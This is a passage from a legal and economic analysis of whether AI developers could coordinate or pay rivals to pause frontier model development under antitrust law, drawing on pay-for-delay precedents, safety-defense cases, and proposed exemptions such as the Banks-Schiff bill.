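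In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a theater company sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to put restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received it, and knew that the plan would work only if they all joined. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to infer an agreement among the distributors without proof that they had discussed it with one another. If a fund published a list of participants and waited for the last one to sign, a court could likewise infer an agreement among them.

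The source of the fund's money also matters. If the leader supplied most of it, the plaintiff would trace the payment back to the leader and call the fund an intermediary. A government that required the pause by law and paid compensation from taxes would avoid both problems.

### A pause that settles a real lawsuit

A paid pause would most resemble a drug settlement if it ended a genuine dispute over patents or trade secrets. Suppose a leading developer sues a rival for copying a training method, then settles by paying the rival to stop certain work for a time. The plaintiff would be paying the defendant, even though the defendant is the one that might owe money. A court would probably apply Actavis, because the leader might have won the right to stop some of that work.

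Suppose again that the leader gains 30 for each year without the rival. If it has an even chance of winning a two-year injunction, it expects litigation to give it one year without the rival. Suppose also that settling would save it 10 in legal costs and that it pays the rival 25. To recover the other 15, it needs at least another half year without the rival, so it will not accept a pause shorter than 18 months.

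Trade secrets give a developer less protection than a patent gives a brand-name drug maker. A trade-secret owner can stop a competitor from using stolen information, but not from discovering it independently. Courts often limit an injunction to the head start gained from the theft. The leading developer therefore cannot argue that its rival would have had to wait until a fixed expiry date anyway.

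The settlement's terms also have to match the dispute. KEI's *SCOTUS rules in 5-3 opinion that pay-for-delay settlement agreements are not immune* quotes Breyer's point that even a valid patent gives no right to exclude products that don't infringe it. If the lawsuit is about one training method and the rival agrees to stop training frontier models altogether, most of the pause goes beyond what the leader could have won in court. Geneva's promise not to sell any version of Hytrin, even one that didn't infringe Abbott's patent, raised the same problem on a smaller scale. A court could judge the part of the pause that covers the disputed method under Actavis and treat the rest like the agreement in Palmer.

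Developers that wanted a pause might be tempted to start a lawsuit just to settle it. They would need a real claim. A court would look at when the dispute began, whether the accused company had defended itself seriously, and whether the two had discussed a slowdown before either consulted a lawyer about patents.

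## Whether safety could excuse a paid pause, in court or by exemption

Under the per se rule, AI developers accused of an illegal pause would not be helped by evidence that their models were dangerous. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal even though it was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that higher ones improved the defense of the poor. Safety can therefore matter in court only if the developers first persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason, and it may not help them even then.

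### When engineers said competition was dangerous

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978 without deciding whether the fear was justified. Justice Stevens wrote that courts applying the rule of reason consider how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good. He called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that exempting dangerous goods and services would practically repeal the Act.

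Felstead doubts that courts would accept a claim that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry, and AI developers would find it hard to avoid making that claim. A developer can hold back its own dangerous model without anyone's agreement. It wants its rivals to agree because they might otherwise take its customers while it waits, so it is arguing that competition makes AI unsafe.

Developers could still distinguish a pause from the engineers' ban, which covered every project, simple or complicated, and every client, however expert. A pause that applied only to models that failed a published test would restrict much less. Stevens also accepted that a profession's rules may promote competition. An agreement to publish safety results in a common format would probably do so, because customers could use the results to choose between models, whereas an agreement to stop building models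 leaves them with less to choose from.

### Dentists and college athletes

In FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986), insurers had asked for patients' x-rays to check whether expensive treatment was necessary. A group of dentists agreed to withhold them, arguing that insurers who relied on x-rays alone would refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason and unanimously ruled against the dentists. It compared their argument to the engineers', and added that the FTC had found no evidence that insurers' use of x-rays would harm patients anyway.

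The dentists also claimed that Indiana law prohibited what the insurers were doing. The Court replied that even if it did, that would not entitle competitors to stop it themselves. The same reasoning would count against an AI developer that paid a reckless rival to stop work. Even if the rival were breaking a safety law, the usual remedy would be to report it.

NCAA v. Alston (2021) suggests that the Court has not become more lenient. The college sports association had limited the education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships, that schools could offer athletes. It argued that it deserved gentler treatment than a business because it served educational goals. Justice Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that the Court had regularly refused such requests from defendants with important social goals, including the engineers. He added that the association could take its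 case to Congress.

The lower courts did credit the association with one benefit, accepting that some viewers prefer amateur sport and that limits on pay might give them a product they wanted. Developers could similarly argue that customers value AI from an industry that stops when a test goes badly. They would need evidence that customers want this enough to accept slower improvement, and the subscribers suing in Buist v. Anthropic say they do not.

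### Harm to people outside the market

The developers' better argument is that a disaster would mostly hurt people who never bought their product. A bridge's owner wants it to stand, and courts can make the engineer pay if it falls. But a company buying an AI model has much less reason to pay extra to protect strangers, and no developer can pay more in damages than it owns. Customers' choices will therefore produce less safety than the public needs, however well informed they are.

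Suppose a pause costs AI customers 40 in later or worse products. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of a disaster by one percentage point was worth 1,000 to everyone outside the companies, or 25 times as much. But American courts generally look for benefits in the market where the companies stopped competing. In United States v. Philadelphia National Bank (1963), a merger case, the Supreme Court refused to let benefits in one market excuse harm in another.

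AI customers would suffer in the disaster too, so part of the 1,000 belongs to them. If their share is 2%, they would gain 20 but lose 40, so the pause would leave them worse off. If it is 10%, they would gain 100 and be better off. A court that accepted this arithmetic could approve some pauses without counting anyone outside the market. But it would have to trust the companies' estimate of the risk and explain why Professional Engineers allowed it to count a benefit that comes from reducing competition.

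Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by tests, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. That is possible, but people who drive over a bridge have no contract with the engineer either, and Stevens wrote that the danger to the public did not change his analysis. The AI risks differ mainly in scale. A judge facing strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe would probably find some way to avoid ordering a developer to resume work, but companies could hardly rely on that when deciding whether to sign a contract.

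European law has given outsiders more weight. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. Buyers would pay more for a machine but recover the money through lower electricity bills. The Commission also counted society's benefit from less pollution, which it put at more than seven times the extra purchase cost. This is a rare example of a regulator approving an agreement among competitors to withdraw harmful products, though the makers weren't paying one another. Under the Commission's narrower 2023 guidelines, a benefit to society counts only if the people who receive it substantially overlap with the buyers.

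### The best American precedent

United States v. Brown University (1993) is a more favorable precedent for developers. The eight Ivy League universities and MIT had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and jointly decided how much a family should pay when a student was admitted to more than one of them. The Justice Department sued in 1991. The Ivy League universities settled, but MIT went to trial and lost.

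The Third Circuit set that ruling aside. It told the trial court to consider MIT's claim that the agreement opened these universities to more poor students, because money that would have gone to bidding for the most desirable applicants went to those in need. The Third Circuit saw a difference between MIT and the engineers and dentists, whose claims about the public interest had also served their own finances. MIT said it made no money from the agreement, and the court thought a motive other than profit deserved a fuller hearing.

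A leading developer that paid a rival to pause while continuing its own work could not use this reasoning, since it would expect to profit. Two developers that both slowed down at a real cost to themselves would be closer to MIT. But they would still be businesses with investors, and a recipient that was paid more than it lost would profit from the pause. The Third Circuit also relied on a distinction between universities and ordinary companies, which the Supreme Court gave little weight in Alston. The Third Circuit's decision does not bind the California court hearing Buist.

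MIT never had to prove its claim, because the government settled. In 1994 Congress exempted some financial-aid agreements between universities that admitted students without regard to their ability to pay. The exemption expired in 2022. That year former students sued 17 universities, alleging that the schools had broken this condition by favoring wealthy applicants. By 2024 several of the schools had agreed to pay more than $280 million in total. An exemption for AI developers could lead to similar lawsuits if it depended on why they had paused.

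### Why pay, and why a rival?

Even if a court counted safety as a benefit, the companies could lose if a less restrictive agreement would have worked about as well. Alston helps them somewhat, since Gorsuch wrote that businesses don't have to use the least restrictive means. But a plaintiff could suggest alternatives that involve no payment, such as sharing test results and methods for fixing dangerous models, delaying only the models that failed testing, or having all the companies pause.

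Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down asked for no money. A plaintiff challenging a paid pause would use it much as the FTC used ordinary drug settlements against Impax, as evidence that companies can agree without a payment. The offer is weaker evidence than those settlements, because hundreds of drug companies had settled without paying, while no AI developers are known to have completed an unpaid pause.

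In the earlier example, where both companies slow down, the rival loses 15 in sales profit. Suppose it values the added safety at 8. It would refuse an unpaid pause but accept one with a payment of 7. The leader gains 5 in sales profit and values the safety at 10, so it would pay up to 15. Any payment from 7 to 15 would suit both companies, but only the first 7 is necessary. A court could treat the rest the way it treats the unexplained part of a reverse payment.

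The 8 is a private judgment, so a rival that wanted more money could claim it was hardly worried about a disaster, and a leader that wanted the deal might not dispute the claim. An auditor could roughly check the lost sales, but not how worried the rival's directors were. Limiting payments to documented losses would be easier to enforce, although in this example it would allow a payment of 15 when 7 was enough.

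The companies would find it harder to explain why the money has to come from a competitor. A charity or a government could pay the same 7 without an interest in the rival's customers. The companies might reply that nobody else had offered, which would be reasonable if they had asked. A court should not treat a nonexistent government program as an alternative they could have chosen. But if they had never looked for another payer, the court could reasonably suspect that the leader wanted to choose which rival slowed down and for how long.

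The leader could also pay the rival for something other than stopping. For example, it might hire the rival's idle engineers and computers for safety research and publish the results. Courts would then have something to value, and they would ask what the research was worth, as they do with side deals between drug companies.

### What permission could cover

Developers unsure how a court would see their agreement could ask the government for advice, an exemption or an order before any lawsuit, or they could merge.

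| Route | Could it cover a coordinated pause? | Could it cover a rival's payment? | Would it stop private suits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter | Yes, if the department agreed | In theory, but approval is unlikely | No |
| New guidelines on collaboration | They could describe acceptable pauses | Probably only shared costs | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Only limits that a joint project needs | Shared research costs | No, but it can limit damages |
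| Defense Production Act agreement | Possibly, with a federal sponsor | Possibly, in an approved plan | It gives companies a defense |
| Banks-Schiff bill (not law) | Yes | Unclear | It would give companies a defense |
| Binding government limit | Yes | Only if the law provides for it | Mostly |
| Public money | Yes, if each developer deals with the government alone | It replaces the payment | Mostly |
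| Merger | The buyer could stop the rival's work | Yes, as the purchase price | No |

### Asking the antitrust agencies

A company can request a business review, in which it describes a planned agreement to the Justice Department and asks whether the department would challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favorable letter makes prosecution very unlikely if the company was honest about its plans, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

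The process can also be slow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) objects that these reviews often take months, while researchers who discover a dangerous capability may need to call another company the same day. But in 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days. A review that fast would suit a plan to share test results, but the agencies would probably be quick to refuse a plan to pay a competitor to stop work.

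The agencies could instead publish general guidance. They issued guidelines on collaborations between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The FTC and the Justice Department have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked in its comment for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. Several other groups did the same, but the agencies had issued none by August 2026.

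The International Center for Law & Economics argues that unclear rules do the most harm by keeping companies from starting projects. It cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. This harm is real but hard to measure, because companies have other reasons to keep unreleased models from competitors. Better evidence comes from Chris Meserole, who runs an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security reports his testimony that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

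Guidance would help most with conversations like those, which are probably legal already. It could also describe a pause that the agencies would judge under the rule of reason. But guidelines can only explain how the agencies read the law, not change it, so they could not authorize a safety defense that Professional Engineers rules out. The Buist plaintiffs could have sued regardless of the guidelines.

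The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. If companies notify the government of a qualifying venture, a plaintiff who wins can recover only its actual loss instead of three times as much. In the earlier subscription example, that would reduce damages from $360 million to $120 million. Since the Act would not cover most pauses, Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a process that is open, temporary and subject to review.

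### An agreement under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already gives companies one route to a coordinated plan that private plaintiffs would struggle to challenge. It lets the federal government bring competitors together in a voluntary agreement when conditions may threaten national defense. A company has a defense under federal and state antitrust law if it can show that it followed the approved plan and was not using it to evade the law.

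A federal official has to sponsor the agreement, and the attorney general has to approve it after consulting the FTC's chairman. The attorney general must find that the agreement's purpose could not reasonably be achieved with a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. The companies would therefore have to explain, before the pause began, why it required one rival to pay another.

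Nothing in the section forbids such a payment, and an approved plan could include one. But governments have mostly used these agreements to increase supply. The Federal Emergency Management Agency organized one for medical equipment in 2020, and a 2025 executive order called for another on nuclear fuel. A plan to reduce production would be unusual, although the Act's definition of national defense is broad enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Such a plan would also need an administration that wanted a slowdown.

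### The Banks-Schiff bill

Congress could pass an exemption. In 2015 it passed one for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The agencies had announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not stop such sharing, but some companies still feared private suits.

Lawmakers have tried several times in 2026 to do something similar for AI. Representative Bob Latta proposed the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed a closely related amendment to the annual defense bill on July 13, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in that bill. Banks and Schiff also introduced a separate bill on July 23, and a House version appeared the same day. None of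 these appears to have become law.

The U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers risks such as theft by China, help with biological weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control. Companies could share information and assistance to reduce those risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, provided they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

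The sponsors have publicized only the first of these powers. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) quotes 16 supporters, including Google and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The supporters discuss sharing information, coordinating defenses and stopping Chinese espionage, and none mentions pausing development.

An article in Just Security gives a reason for including delays. (Its writers work at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.) If two American companies have similar new models, a Chinese developer needs access to only one of them to copy its abilities. Unless both companies restrict release, the one that does may lose sales without preventing the copying. Companies might also want to give the government more time to test a model before release than the 30 days a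 recent executive order suggests, but fear falling behind competitors if they do it alone. These are good reasons for a coordinated delay, but neither requires a payment.

The wording became more favorable to the companies between June and July. The June version covered companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, while the July bill covers the agreement itself. Under the June version, the Justice Department or the FTC could remove the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Under the bill, the FTC gets no notice, and the Justice Department can ask a court to stop the pause if the companies cannot prove their purpose or if the department shows that the pause would probably increase the covered risks overall.

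The bill doesn't mention payments. It defines assistance to include hardware, personnel and "other resources", which might include money, but the part about assistance expressly does not permit competitors to divide a market. The part about delays has no such limit, so a developer could argue that Congress had left room for a paid pause even if it resembled market division. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists market allocation among the things that stay illegal. If the sponsors mean that to apply to delays, they should say so in the bill.

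The exclusive-purpose requirement would probably stop the worst deals. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than "an insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose. A leader that pays 20 for a one-sided pause and gains 30 in sales would find this almost impossible to prove. If both companies slow down and the leader pays 15, it recovers 5 from sales and has to justify the other 10 by its fear of a disaster. A court might treat the 5 as a side effect, or decide that a third of the payment is not insubstantial.

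Each company has to prove its own purpose. A rival that loses 15 by pausing and is paid 15 can say that it paused for safety and that the payment only covered its loss. If it is paid 25, the extra 10 looks like a separate reason to pause.

The bill has other gaps. It requires notice but not approval, and it sets no waiting period, time limit or independent test of the danger. The notice would be secret, and the department could use it only to seek an injunction, so customers might never learn that a competitor had paid for the pause. The drug companies' filings are confidential too, but the FTC publishes counts of what they contain. If Congress wants to allow compensation, it could require the companies to disclose the amount, limit it to audited losses and end the protection after a fixed period. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission.

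### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei's call in September 2026 for permission to coordinate a slowdown made this dispute much bigger. Three days after his essay appeared, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson also said that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. According to Law360, the administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

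The suspicion has a sound economic basis. In the earlier example, a third developer that kept working made a paid pause unprofitable by taking most of the customers the rival gave up. Regulation that kept the third developer out would make the pause profitable again. But someone who sincerely feared a disaster would also ask for both, since a slowdown achieves little if newcomers ignore it. The request is therefore poor evidence of the companies' motives, and the details of the exemption matter more. A company interested only in safety should be willing to accept a ban on profiting from the pause.

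Some critics reject letting the companies organize a slowdown themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Karpf doubts that evaluators working inside a developer would stay independent without government enforcement. Unlike bank supervisors, they would not have that power behind them, and they might hope for a much better-paid job at the company they are checking.

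Most of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel in November also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought the Professional Engineers decision might forbid agencies to weigh safety against lost competition, and said the agencies lacked the expertise to do so anyway. That expert preferred guidance because agencies can correct it more easily than Congress can correct a statute. At least one expert accepted that explicit coordination needed either guidance or an exemption.

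The Chamber did not say how many experts answered, so the panel is a sample of informed opinion rather than a survey. The experts' preference makes sense for shared testing and warnings. It is less convincing for a coordinated pause, because guidance cannot remove the rule in Professional Engineers, which one of the experts cited. If policymakers want competitors to be able to agree on a pause, they will probably need a statute. If they don't want such agreements, they should say so, because vague encouragement could lead companies into one that exposes them to treble damages.

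Informal encouragement from the White House would not protect a paid pause from antitrust liability. In the 1930s, large oil companies bought surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep it from lowering prices, and later argued that federal officials had known about the program and approved of it. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum (1940), the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal way to get approval and they had not used it.

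### Government limits and public money

A law that required developers to stop when their models crossed a danger threshold would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the developers would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. Developers could lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint petitions to the government.

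A state could impose a limit too. In Parker v. Brown (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California program that kept part of the raisin crop off the market to raise prices, because the state had adopted and enforced it. Under later cases, the state must have a clear policy and must actively supervise any private companies that carry it out, so California could not simply announce that AI developers were free to make their own arrangements.

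A government limit also removes most of the need to pay a rival, because the rival would have to slow down even if no one paid it and would know that the leader was under the same order. Lawmakers might still want to compensate companies with unusually large losses, to make the law fairer or easier to pass.

Congress has even arranged for competitors to fund one another's exit. By 2003, too many boats were fishing for groundfish off the Pacific coast. The government bought out 91 trawlers and their permits for about $46 million, including a loan of roughly $36 million that the remaining fishermen had to repay through a fee on their catch. It was reasonable to make them pay because they benefited from having fewer competitors. A private agreement to do the same would have been very risky under antitrust law, but this program was public, the fishermen voted on the fee, and regulators still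 limited what the remaining boats could catch.

An AI program could copy that design. The government would limit both the leader and the rival, pay the rival's audited loss of 15, and recover 5 from the leader because its sales had risen by that much. Taxpayers would cover the other 10. Without the limit on the leader, the program would only finance the leader's advantage. In the example, taxpayers would get 1,000 in added safety for their 10, though voters might not like paying a very rich company.

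### Buying the rival

A leading AI developer could avoid needing a pause agreement with a rival by buying the rival and then stopping its research. Under Copperweld v. Independence Tube (1984), a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, so the later decision to stop would not be an agreement between competitors. The purchase price would compensate the rival's shareholders.

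The government could review the merger first, and federal law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. If the leader has 45% of the market and the rival 30%, merging them raises that total by 2,700 points, to more than 5,600. Under their 2023 guidelines, regulators presume harm when a merger raises the total by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The companies would have to overcome that presumption, and they could not easily do so by citing safety, because Philadelphia National Bank was itself a merger case.

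In June 2026 Ferguson said that "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a competitor to shut it down, are hard to identify in AI, where buyers more often want technology to improve their own products (MLex, 2026). But he said he was ready to act if documents showed that a deal was meant to eliminate a competitive threat. A leader that openly bought a rival to stop its work would supply that evidence itself. The purchase would also end the rival's independence permanently, even though the danger it addressed might last only a year.
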